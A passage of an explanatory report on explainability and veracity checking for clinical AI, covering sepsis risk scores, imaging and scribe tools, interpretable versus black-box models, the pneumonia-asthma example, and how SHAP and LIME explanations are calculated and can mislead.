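# Explainability and Veracity Checking for Clinical AI: What Clinicians Can Reasonably Expect to Understand about a Model

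## What kinds of AI do clinicians use, and what is there to understand about them?

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes in information about a patient and returns a prediction, a label or a piece of text. Its developers fitted a calculation to many past cases instead of writing the rules by hand. Hospitals use it to warn of sepsis, point out abnormalities on scans, label structures in surgical video and draft clinic notes. The calculation in many of these tools is too large for anyone to follow.

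Explainability and veracity checking are easy to confuse. Explainability is the degree to which someone can explain why a model produced its outputs. Veracity checking means testing whether a model's statements are true, or whether a named source supports them. A doctor can check the veracity of a drafted note by comparing it with what the patient told her and striking out a wrong dose, without knowing how the software produced it.

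### How widely clinicians use these tools

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, 72% of US physicians had at least one AI application in their own practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which applications their practice offers. Most of the use involves text. Respondents used AI more often for summaries of research and standards of care (39%) and for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%) than for help with diagnosis (17%).

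British rheumatologists favour text tools even more strongly. Of 173 respondents in *Perceptions, knowledge and adoption of artificial intelligence in rheumatology*, 66% used large language models, which are trained to produce text, such as ChatGPT, and only 2% used AI-based diagnostic tools. Both surveys probably undercount the use of risk scores, because hospitals switch them on for everyone and a doctor who receives a sepsis alert may not think of it as AI.

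Ambient scribes, which are software that drafts clinicians' notes, have spread quickly in the United States. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reports that 62.6% of the 2,784 hospitals using records software from Epic Systems, the country's largest vendor, had adopted a scribe by June 2025. That count includes every hospital whose parent health system had installed a scribe or was installing one, so the share of clinicians who use one may be much lower. In Britain, 14% of the 1,003 general practitioners in *Ambient AI in primary care* used a scribe in August 2025, and 46% had no plans to.

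### Four kinds of tool

The Epic Sepsis Model calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, using data from the patient's record, including age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, drugs given and procedures. According to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using the model's second version in August 2025. Clinicians mostly see the score as an alert, which fires when the score passes a threshold. What comes with the alert varies by hospital. Stanford uses a related score for general deterioration, based on 31 measures. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes an alert sent there to both nurse and physician at a score of 65, with instructions to hold a short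 structured meeting and go through a checklist.

An image reader takes the pixel brightness values of a radiograph, scan or slide and returns a label or a probability, such as "pneumonia, 0.87". The radiologist may also see a box or a coloured overlay on the image. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers built many such models to detect COVID pneumonia on chest X-rays and CT scans. These models remain among the most instructive examples because other researchers later analysed them in detail.

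Surgical video models do similar work on video from the camera inside the patient. *Can surgeons trust AI?* (Brandenburg, Müller-Stich and colleagues, 2025) describes an application in keyhole removal of the gallbladder. Before cutting, the surgeon should reach the "critical view of safety", in which only the gallbladder's duct and artery can be seen entering it. The model assesses this view from the video, and the surgeon can see the result as highlighting on the screen. Brandenburg and colleagues note that concrete use of AI in surgery is still limited.

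Ambient scribes are one clinical use of large language models. With the patient's consent, the tool records the conversation and drafts a formatted note for the clinician to review, edit and sign. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, stresses that this draft is not a direct record of the visit. The software captures sound, converts it to digital data, transcribes it and then reshapes the text into a note, and an error can enter at any stage. Other language models answer typed questions with a paragraph of prose. Both kinds of output may contain claims that their source does not support, often called hallucinations when the model has invented them. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, add that fluent output gives little insight into where a statement came from.

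### Where the numbers come from

To train a model, developers choose a form of calculation with adjustable numbers. They supply past cases for which they know the answer, which may be a diagnosis, an outcome or an expert label. This answer is called the reference standard, and developers judge the model against it. A computer then changes the numbers, usually in small steps, to bring the outputs closer to the known answers. The Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts trained the second Epic model on about 250,000 encounters with their own patients from early 2023, and tested it on later patients who were not part of the training (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

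The form of the calculation decides how much a person can read off the result. Epic's first sepsis model was a logistic regression, which in its standard form is

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ)).

Each x is an input, such as heart rate, and each b is a fitted number called a coefficient. If the coefficient for heart rate is positive, a faster pulse raises the predicted risk. Anyone with the list of coefficients could work out a patient's score on paper.

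The second version is a gradient-boosted tree model. A single decision tree is a flowchart that might check whether the pulse is above 110 and, if so, whether the lactate is above 2. Each path ends in a number. Boosting fits one small tree, fits another to the remaining error, and repeats this, often for hundreds of rounds. The score comes from the sum of the trees' outputs. A clinician could read any one of the trees, but the effect of a pulse of 115 on the score now depends on all the trees and the rest of the patient's record.

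Image readers and language models are neural networks with millions or billions of fitted weights. Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by some of these weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the output to the next layer. Baydili and colleagues explain that a deep network derives its own features from nearly raw data, whereas with older methods developers picked the relevant features beforehand. Language models are trained mostly to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing.

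This training procedure doesn't produce reasons. A clinical reason links a finding to a conclusion in a way that a colleague can dispute. For example, a clinician might reason that the tissues may be short of oxygen because the lactate is high. A weight of 0.0137 in the model's twentieth layer doesn't contain a link like this. The computer kept that value because the whole set of weights reduced the error. The weight contributes to many different outputs, and its effect depends on the weights around it. A second training run could reach the same accuracy with different values.

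The procedure also does not distinguish a cause of illness from a consequence of it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large set of unselected variables. A visit from a priest was a strong predictor. This signal is statistically valid, but it would fail as soon as the hospital changed its chaplaincy arrangements.

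### The tool, the output and the calculation

A clinician who says she wants to understand a model could mean any of three things. She may want to understand the tool as a whole, including what it is for, which patients' data its developers trained it on, and how often it is wrong. She may want to understand one output, including which inputs mattered for this patient and how certain the result is. Or she may want to understand how the model calculates its output from the inputs.

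Error rates are a property of the tool, and three measures appear in nearly every study. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. The area under the curve is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1.0 means it is perfect.

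Suppose a 66-year-old man is on a ward at the University of Michigan, and his sepsis score rises to 20 overnight. Suppose also that the hospital has set its alert at 14, the score at which Wong and colleagues found the model detected 60% of sepsis cases there. The alert fires, and his doctor comes to check on him.

She can know a good deal about the tool. Specificity at that threshold was 83%, and about 4.1% of the Michigan encounters in the analysis involved sepsis. Among 1,000 such patients, about 41 will develop it. The model flags about 25 of them and misses 16, but it also flags about 163 of the 959 who will not develop sepsis, so roughly seven in eight alerts are false. In the first hour of care, the model gives no reliable score without a blood count, so the study had to leave out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. The same score can also mean something different at another hospital.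 At Emory Healthcare in Georgia, the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 37, so a score of 20 would not have triggered an alert there.

She knows less about this one output. The score is not a percentage; Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis at their hospitals. Reading it as a percentage would assume that the model is calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks match observed frequencies. If her screen lists the inputs that raised the score, she has some explanation of why he was flagged, but she would still need to ask whether the list is accurate.

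The clinician can't see any of the calculation. To follow it, she would have to trace the patient's record through every tree in the model and add up the results, and she has no access to the trees and no time to do this. She can still decide how seriously to take the alert. It justifies going to the bedside, and what she finds there will count for more than the score.

Even the error rates depend on the reference standard. Dutta and colleagues scored the same model on the same 198,494 encounters against three accepted definitions of sepsis, and the area under the curve was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. There is even less evidence about AI scribes. In the British survey, 32% of users said that errors occurred often or always, but this is an impression from 141 doctors rather than a measured rate.

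Clinicians say they mostly want knowledge of the tool. In the American survey, 88% of physicians rated validation of safety and efficacy by a trusted body as important for adoption. For *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools* (2025), Rai, Hurley and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians in 2023 about software that infers mental states from phone and sensor data. Seven brought up accuracy and validation, six wanted clear criteria for how the software classifies people, and one asked to see which variables had contributed. These are small numbers from open conversations, and they show what came to mind rather than how clinicians would rank their needs. Still, they fit Abgrall and colleagues' observation that engineers care about a model's inner workings, partly for debugging, while clinicians care whether the output makes clinical sense.

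### Interpretable, explainable, faithful, plausible

Authors use "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently. Abgrall and colleagues define interpretability as the degree to which a human can understand a model's internal workings, and use explainability for techniques that make an opaque model's decisions understandable, typically after the fact. Brandenburg and colleagues call these techniques "interpretability methods", and summarise explainable AI as interpretability tailored to different users. A surgeon who reads "interpretable" in a product description therefore cannot tell whether she could follow the model itself or would only be given explanations of its decisions. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers to let users "interpret" a high-risk system's output, but does not set a particular level of explainability.

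In this report, an interpretable model is one whose whole calculation a person can follow, such as a short points score or a small decision tree. A black-box model is one whose calculation is too large or complex for a person to follow, or whose owner keeps it secret. Even a logistic regression, which is simple enough to follow, is a black box to a clinician who cannot get its coefficients. Explainability, in the broad sense defined earlier, applies to both kinds of model.

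A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black-box model's output, produced afterwards by a separate method. It is often a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered that output. For images, it is usually a saliency map, a coloured overlay that marks the parts said to have influenced the result. Explanations also differ in scope. Brandenburg and colleagues imagine a model that predicts survival after removal of the oesophagus. A global explanation would address the model's general behaviour, such as which factors weigh most across all patients, while a local explanation would address which factors weigh most in its output for a particular patient.

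Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually determined the output, and plausibility is the degree to which it seems sensible to a clinician, whether or not it is faithful. The COVID X-ray models illustrate the difference. Abgrall and colleagues describe how researchers examined several of them with saliency maps and with a second technique that alters images to bring out the features separating one class from another. Some of the models relied on shortcuts such as the patient's position or the letter "R" that radiographers place beside the right side of the body. If a model relied on the letter, an overlay highlighting it would be faithful, even though it would look absurd to a radiologist. An overlay highlighting the lower lobes instead would look right but misrepresent what determined the output, and it would probably encourage automation bias (the tendency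 to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it).

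## Must a model that clinicians can read be less accurate?

An interpretable model needs no post-hoc explanation because people can follow its calculation directly. Developers still often choose black boxes, as Epic did for its second sepsis model. The usual justification is greater accuracy, but how much accuracy a black box adds depends mostly on the type of data. With tables of patient data, readable models usually perform about as well as black boxes. With images and free text, black boxes are still more accurate, and the alternatives that come closest to matching them are only partly readable.

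### Three models that a person can follow

A logistic regression adds up one contribution per input. The total is the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the odds of the outcome, and a fixed formula converts it into a risk. Take an invented model that predicts death within 30 days in patients admitted with an infection. Every patient starts at −3.0. The model adds 0.8 if the patient is over 65 and 1.2 if the lactate is above 2 mmol/L. A 72-year-old with a lactate of 3.1 gets both:

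log-odds = −3.0 + 0.8 + 1.2 = −1.0

risk = 1 / (1 + e^1.0) = 0.27, or about 27%.

A doctor can redo this sum and see what each finding contributed. The contributions add up as log-odds but not as percentages. A patient with neither finding has a 4.7% risk. Older age alone raises it to 10%, and high lactate alone to 14%. High lactate contributes 1.2 to the sum at any age, but it raises the risk by about 9 percentage points in a younger patient and 17 in an older one.

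A points score is the same calculation in whole numbers. If one point stands for 0.4 on the log-odds scale, age scores 2 and lactate scores 3, and a table printed beside the score gives a risk of 27% for 5 points. Physicians have developed hundreds of such scores. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, warns that rounding a regression's coefficients into points tends to give inaccurate scores. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a score by hand, adding, dropping and rounding variables. RiskSLIM, a program from her group, instead searches the whole numbers from −10 to 10 for the set of points that minimises

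prediction error + λ × number of inputs used.

Here λ (lambda) is the penalty for complexity. If a developer measures error as the share of patients misclassified and sets λ to 0.01, an extra input stays in the model only if it cuts error by at least one percentage point.

In a logistic regression, the effect of each input is a straight line unless someone first divides the input into ranges. This works badly for body temperature, where very low and very high values are both dangerous. A generalised additive model uses a curve for each input instead:

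log-odds = b₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + f₃(lactate) + …

To use the model, a clinician finds her patient's temperature on the horizontal axis of the temperature curve, reads the contribution off the vertical axis, and adds up the contributions as before. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) fitted such curves to data on pneumonia patients. Its temperature curve is low between 36 and 40°C, somewhat higher between 32 and 36°C, and much higher above 40.5°C. The model also includes a few terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, which a clinician can read from a heat map.

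In a decision tree, the invented patient's path might be "Is the lactate above 2?" (yes) and then "Is the patient over 65?" (yes). If 200 patients in the training data followed the same path and 54 died, the tree gives a risk of 27%. A tree can use age for patients with a high lactate and blood pressure for everyone else. The risk jumps at each threshold, so patients with lactates of 2.0 and 2.1 may get very different predictions. Trees can also grow too large to read. Rudin notes that the standard methods, which add one condition at a time, might use 200 conditions where 5 would give the same accuracy. POTTER, a risk calculator for emergency surgery, consists of decision trees, and the surgeon answers only the questions on her patient's path.

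### The asthma pattern

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an area under the curve of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. Caruana and colleagues explain why the researchers nevertheless decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients.

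Another method in the comparison produced readable if-then rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The data recorded how patients fared after treatment, but a doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know how they would fare without it. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent patients with asthma home without the care that had lowered their risk.

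Caruana and colleagues are certain that the neural networks contained the same pattern, although they inferred this from the rules rather than observing it in the networks. They knew ways to correct a network for asthma, such as retraining it without the asthma patients. They were more worried about similar patterns that the rules had not revealed. For example, if pregnant women also received unusually aggressive treatment, a network might rate pregnancy as protective and recommend sending them home.

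An ordinary accuracy test would probably not have exposed the problem. The asthma patients in the test data had received the same kind of care as those in the training data, so they had also done well. Predicting a low risk for them would have raised a model's score.

The logistic regression contained the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the negative coefficient for asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

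Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted their additive model, with 46 curves and 10 pair terms, to 14,199 patients from the same project, of whom 10.9% had died. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did too, possibly for the same reason, though the original project had not noticed either pattern. The curve for heart rate had such an odd shape that they went back to the data and found that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, which meant that it was normal or that nobody had measured it.

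Setting the asthma curve to zero removes the false benefit but does not show how much danger an untreated patient with asthma is in. The data contain few such patients, so an expert who redraws the curve upwards has to rely on clinical judgement. Whether the model needs this repair depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the original model good for a health insurer, who wants to predict deaths under existing care, but not for deciding on treatment.

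### Is the trade-off a myth?

DARPA, the US defence research agency, once published a chart on which accuracy falls steadily as models become easier to explain. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, points out that the chart was not based on any data. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, though her claim is mainly about structured data, that is, tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or number of previous admissions. She argues that when such data is well prepared, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex and simple models.

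Rudin also argues that comparisons usually hold the dataset fixed, whereas in practice a developer who can read a model may notice a fault in the data, correct it and fit the model again. The zero heart rates in the pneumonia data are an example of such a fault. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from reading the results and reprocessing the data.

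Rudin also gives a mathematical reason to expect that accurate simple models exist. She uses the term "Rashomon set" for all the models whose accuracy on a given finite dataset is within a small margin of the best. Very different methods often perform about equally well on the same data, which suggests that this set is often large and varied. If it is, it probably includes some models that a simpler function can approximate closely, and so it probably includes a simple model too. This argument makes it plausible that a simple model exists but doesn't prove it. Rudin acknowledges that even when a good simple model exists, finding it can be very hard computationally.

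Rudin's examples come mostly from outside medicine. COMPAS, a secret score that US courts use to predict reoffending, takes in more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, three if-then rules based on age, sex and previous offences performed about as well. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but an interpretable model did just as well as a black box. She writes that she has never come across a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box, though she allows that one may exist.

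In *The Allure of Simplicity*, the philosopher Thomas Grote (2023) compares several responses to opaque medical models and judges interpretability by design the most promising. But he objects that Rudin's case against the trade-off is empirical, so a new kind of black box could refute it for any given task. Her case is hard to make in medicine, where nearly all the recent breakthroughs in AI have come from deep learning. Grote thinks a regression or a decision tree is unlikely to match a deep network that performs extremely well.

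There is also no formal proof that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability exists, as far as Grote and Buchholz know (*Shaking up the dogma*). They doubt that one would be easy to construct, because interpretability, unlike accuracy, has no precise definition. They accept that simple models can match complex ones on structured data, but add that machine learning offers the largest benefits on unstructured data, where simple models mostly can't.

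### Tables of patient data

The largest collection of medical comparisons supports Rudin. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, published in 2019, covers 71 studies and 282 comparisons between logistic regression and machine learning. In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference in the area under the curve was zero. In the 137 at high risk of bias, machine learning did better on average, by enough that it would raise an area of 0.75 to about 0.81.

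This result has limits. If logistic regression scores 0.75, the confidence interval for the low-bias comparisons is consistent with a machine learning average between 0.71 and 0.78. The studies date from 2016 and 2017, and half of them had 1,250 patients or fewer, which disadvantages flexible methods because they need more data. The most common machine learning method was the classification tree, which can be readable if it is small, so the review does not quite compare readable models with black boxes. And 79% of the studies did not address calibration, so a model that ranked patients well could still have given them the wrong risk percentages.

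Caruana and colleagues had far more data. They tested their additive models on the pneumonia patients and on about 297,000 hospital patients. For the second group, the models predicted readmission within 30 days.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths (area under the curve) | 30-day readmission (area under the curve) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single curves | 0.854 | 0.780 |
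| Additive model with pair terms | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (many trees averaged) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

In predicting readmission, logistic regression scored three points below boosted trees, while the additive model with pair terms matched them. On these data, the regression seems to have been less accurate because of its rigid form rather than its readability. For the pneumonia regression, medical experts had divided age and the other continuous measurements into ranges, such as 69–72 and 73–75 for age. When Caruana and colleagues forced their additive model to use those ranges, its area under the curve fell by about 0.01, which is most of its lead over the regression.

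Recent work has not changed the picture much. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (2025) reviews models that predict which stroke patients will do badly even if doctors reopen the blocked artery. The mean area under the curve was 0.83 for regression models (range 0.78 to 0.87) and 0.81 for machine learning models (range 0.65 to 0.98). The averages come from different studies with different patients, so the difference of 0.02 means little. The wide range for machine learning is more informative, and the review attributes it to small samples and overfitting, which happens when a model fits chance features of its training data. In *Machine learning models for predicting metabolic syndrome* (2026), a study of adults on HIV treatment, logistic regression discriminated best among the main models, though a random forest came close.

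*Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (2025) concludes that no method is best for all tabular datasets. Which one performs best depends on the size of the dataset, the number of inputs and how nonlinear their effects are. The paper recommends working on better data instead of more complex models. This suggests that a hospital choosing a risk score should ask the vendor how a well-built additive model or points score performed on the same patients. If the vendor never tried one, it has little evidence for its claim that the black box is necessary.

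### Images and free text

Readable models are hard to build for images because a single pixel has no clinical meaning. One pixel's brightness doesn't indicate whether a patient has pneumonia, so a list of pixel coefficients would be useless to a radiologist. The pixels must first be converted into features, and neural networks do this much better than earlier methods. Researchers who want a readable image model therefore usually keep the network and make only the last part of the calculation readable.

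A concept-based model bases its diagnosis on named findings. One part estimates, say, how likely it is that a mass has an irregular margin, and another combines several of these estimates into a diagnosis, often with a simple regression. A radiologist can follow how the estimates are combined and overrule a finding she disagrees with, but she cannot see how the network arrived at "irregular margin". The list of findings may also leave out something useful in the image.

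Prototype networks compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. Rudin describes one that identifies birds by measuring how closely the head in a photograph resembles a typical head of each species, doing the same for the throat and feathers, and adding up the weighted similarities. These similarities determine the answer, so in that respect they are a faithful explanation. According to Rudin, such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes her colleagues derived them from.

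The evidence from medicine is thinner. Grote examines a prototype model for mammograms that Barnett and colleagues published in 2021. It classifies breast masses as benign or malignant by comparing their margins with examples, and radiologists had marked the relevant areas on some of the training images. The radiologists in the study had an area under the curve of 0.91, and the model's was roughly seven points lower. Grote notes that this leaves open how the model compares with an unconstrained network, which would show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by making the model readable. Grote and Buchholz later describe the model's accuracy as close to the state of the art, but they cite no figure from a direct comparison.

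Mirai is a neural network that predicts a woman's future risk of breast cancer from her mammogram. AsymMirai, a simplified version, is restricted in a different way: it bases its prediction on differences between the left and right breasts. A radiologist can look at the area of greatest difference and judge whether it matters. But this restriction can also make the model less accurate, because a warning sign that looks the same in both breasts contributes little or nothing to the prediction.

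BagNets, which Grote also discusses, divide an image into small patches, score each one separately and add up the scores. On ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, they came close to the best networks of the time. A map of the patch scores shows exactly what went into the total, but a neural network still scores each patch. Grote calls such hybrids moderately interpretable and reserves strong interpretability for models like regressions and decision trees. He also asks whether a map built into a network's last layers is any more faithful than one added afterwards.

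Grote nevertheless suspects that the gap in imaging is smaller than published scores suggest. Developers tune their models to well-known test collections, and he cites a review in which the top-ranked medical models performed less impressively on a second collection. A constrained model might score slightly lower on the benchmark but perform better in another hospital. He would prefer such a model but says its clinical benefit still needs empirical proof.

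Free text is similarly difficult because the meaning of a word in a doctor's note depends on the words around it. Liu, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, tested whether language models could make better use of such notes. Language models are a type of foundation model, a large model trained on general data and then applied to many tasks. The task in this preprint was to predict which patients sent home from an emergency department would be admitted on a return visit within nine days. The language model summarised each patient's notes and record, then estimated the risk from the summary and the structured data.

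At Weill Cornell Medicine, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had an area under the curve of 0.746 when its instructions included a few example cases and 0.703 when they didn't. Boosted trees on the structured data scored 0.723 and logistic regression 0.691. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, logistic regression scored highest at 0.799, compared with 0.789 for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and 0.720 for boosted trees. The Vanderbilt sample contained only 106 return admissions, so the differences there could easily be due to chance.

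Liu and colleagues think the structured data at Vanderbilt already contained most of the useful information, leaving little for the notes to add. In their results, reading the notes gave an advantage of about two points over boosted trees at one hospital and no measurable advantage at the other. Both language models date from 2025, and stronger ones now available may do better. The summaries could also make the model seem easier to read than it is. About 24% of Gemini's summaries contained at least one unsupported clinical fact, and even an accurate summary would not show how the model turned it into a risk estimate.

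### How a readable model can mislead

Inputs that rise and fall together make individual coefficients unreliable. Creatinine and urea both go up when the kidneys fail. Suppose they nearly always rise together in a dataset, and the pair should add 1.2 to the log-odds. A regression could give each of them 0.6, or it could give creatinine 1.5 and urea −0.3 and make almost the same predictions. A doctor who read the second version might conclude that high urea protects patients. Caruana and colleagues similarly warn that their own curves can change shape when someone adds or removes a correlated input and refits the model.

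This makes the asthma problem harder to fix. If a developer deletes asthma from the data and refits the model, the curves for wheezing and chronic lung disease could show part of the false benefit, because both are common in people with asthma. The error would then be harder to spot. The developer can avoid this by setting the asthma curve to zero and leaving the other curves unchanged.

The readmission model's inputs overlap in another way. One patient with a 93% predicted risk had been an inpatient 40 times, including 19 times in the past year, 10 in the past six months and 4 in the past three. Each count has its own curve, and together the four add 1.1 to the log-odds, which triples the odds of readmission. The four counts are largely one reason measured over overlapping periods, rather than four separate reasons.

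That model also has 4,456 terms, and although each one is readable, nobody will read them all. Caruana and colleagues therefore sort the terms for each patient and look at the largest. They report that fewer than 100 are usually relevant to any one patient. Rudin, citing psychological research, says that people can handle about seven items at once.

People may miss errors even in short models. Grote and Buchholz review experiments in which participants who used a simple, visible model followed its predictions more easily but were no better at correcting its mistakes. The participants were mostly online workers or students with little at stake, so clinicians who use the same model every day might do better.

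A short list of terms from a long model can also mislead. For a patient with an 8.7% predicted risk of readmission, Caruana and colleagues show the six terms that raised the risk most, including a cancer of the womb and a sedative. Together these add about 0.2 to the log-odds. But the patient's risk is slightly below the average of 8.9%, so the other 4,450 terms must have lowered the log-odds by about the same amount. A doctor who saw only the six terms could easily mistake an average-risk patient for a high-risk one, even though all six numbers are accurate.

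## Do explanations of a black-box model show what it used?

A reader who has all the coefficients of a readable model can check whether a six-term summary left out terms that mattered, but a reader of a black-box model has no such list to check against. If the doctor in Michigan sees "high lactate, age, fast pulse" beside a sepsis score, a second program produced that explanation by running calculations on the sepsis model. The explanation may look sensible to her, but whether it shows what the model used depends on what the second program calculated.

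Clinicians are most likely to see four kinds of post-hoc explanation: SHAP and LIME (both types of feature attribution), saliency maps, and counterfactuals, which describe a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. Each method calculates something narrower than the reason for an output, and many problems arise when readers mistake the result for that reason.

### SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a team's winnings among players who had contributed unequally. Lundberg and Lee applied the rule to predictions in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) and called the method SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). SHAP treats the model's inputs as the players. According to *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019), it divides the difference between one patient's prediction and the average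 prediction among those inputs.

An invented model uses lactate and age to predict a patient's risk of dying in hospital. Without either input, it predicts the average risk, 5%, for every patient. For one patient, it predicts 15% from lactate alone, 9% from age alone, and 30% from both. To divide the 25-point rise between the inputs, the program adds them in every possible order and records how far each one moves the prediction.

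| Order | Lactate adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then age | 10 (from 5 to 15) | 15 (from 15 to 30) |
| Age, then lactate | 21 (from 9 to 30) | 4 (from 5 to 9) |
| Average | 15.5 | 9.5 |

Lactate receives 15.5 points and age 9.5, which add up to 25. With n inputs, the same averaging gives input i the value

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are available. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee showed that only one solution in a class of additive explanations has a certain set of desirable properties. One of these is that the numbers assigned to the inputs add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction.

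The 15.5 points that SHAP assigns to lactate are harder to interpret than they look. Alone, lactate adds 10 points and age adds 4, but together they add 25. SHAP divides the extra 11 points equally between them under a fairness rule that doesn't correspond to anything in the model. Withholding this patient's lactate from the model would lower the prediction by 21 points, and supplying lactate alone would raise it by 10, so neither change matches the 15.5 points.

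The 15.5 points describe how the model's output responds to information about lactate, not how the patient would respond to a lower lactate, so they are not a causal effect. A drug that cleared lactate from the blood without treating the infection might cut the predicted risk to 9% and leave the patient as ill as before. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may assume causality when an explanation rests only on correlation. If someone had run SHAP on the pneumonia networks of the 1990s, asthma would probably have received a negative number. That number would have described the networks accurately, but acting on it would have been dangerous.

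The numbers also depend on the comparison group. The 25-point rise starts from an average risk of 5%. With the same model and the same patient, but a comparison group from an intensive care unit where the average prediction is 30%, the numbers would add up to zero. His lactate might then count as lowering his risk, if most of the other patients had a higher one.

Calculating v(S) also involves choosing how to fill in missing inputs. Most models can't run when an input such as lactate is missing, so the program fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the results. It can take those values from patients at random or from patients who resemble this one in the available inputs, which is roughly the approach in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016).

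Suppose a model uses creatinine alone. Its average prediction is 10%, it predicts 30% when creatinine is high, and urea is high in exactly the same patients. If the program fills gaps from similar patients, high urea alone implies a prediction of 30%, and creatinine and urea receive 10 points each. If it fills gaps at random, creatinine receives all 20 points and urea none. A clinician who saw the first list would believe that the model had used urea. The second list is right about this model, but the program had to invent patients with high creatinine and normal urea to produce it. A more complex model might give strange predictions for such patients, because its training data included none.

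Exact calculation is rarely possible. The deterioration score at Stanford uses 31 measures, which can be combined into more than two billion sets. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of inputs grows. The general-purpose version of SHAP therefore approximates by assuming that the inputs are independent and the model is linear. Clinical measurements are seldom independent, and people mostly want explanations for nonlinear models. A later version, Tree SHAP, handles tree-based models such as Epic's second sepsis model. Software for these models often gives the numbers in log-odds, so readers cannot assume that they are percentage points.

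### LIME

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. The program makes thousands of copies of one patient's record, alters the values in each copy at random, and runs the black box on all of them. It then fits a simple model to the black box's outputs, usually a linear regression, and gives most weight to the copies that resemble the patient. In symbols, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

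Σ w(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + a penalty for complexity,

where f is the black box, z is an altered copy and w(z) measures how close that copy is to the patient. The clinician sees the coefficients of g. As *The Need for Standardized Explainability* (2020) points out, SHAP also builds a local approximation of this additive kind, but it takes the weights from Shapley's rule where LIME takes them from the regression.

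Babic, Gerke and colleagues point out in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that a simple model used to explain a black box cannot match it perfectly, because then there would be no difference between the two. A developer can measure how closely the simple model follows the black box for patients similar to the one being treated. If the display omits this figure, the clinician has no way to judge the explanation.

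The explanation also depends on how close to the patient the copies must be. In the pneumonia data, the risk curve for temperature was low from 36 to 40°C and rose steeply above 40.5°C. For a patient at 38°C, copies between 37 and 39°C would produce a flat line, and the explanation would leave temperature out. Copies that ranged up to 41.5°C would produce a rising line, and temperature might be listed first. Both lines fit their copies as well as a straight line can. Because the program alters the copies at random, a second run on the same patient can also give somewhat different coefficients. Babic and colleagues argue that a trustworthy method should ordinarily give similar explanations for similar inputs, and that methods of this kind may fail to do so when the input changes very slightly, such as by a few pixels in an image.

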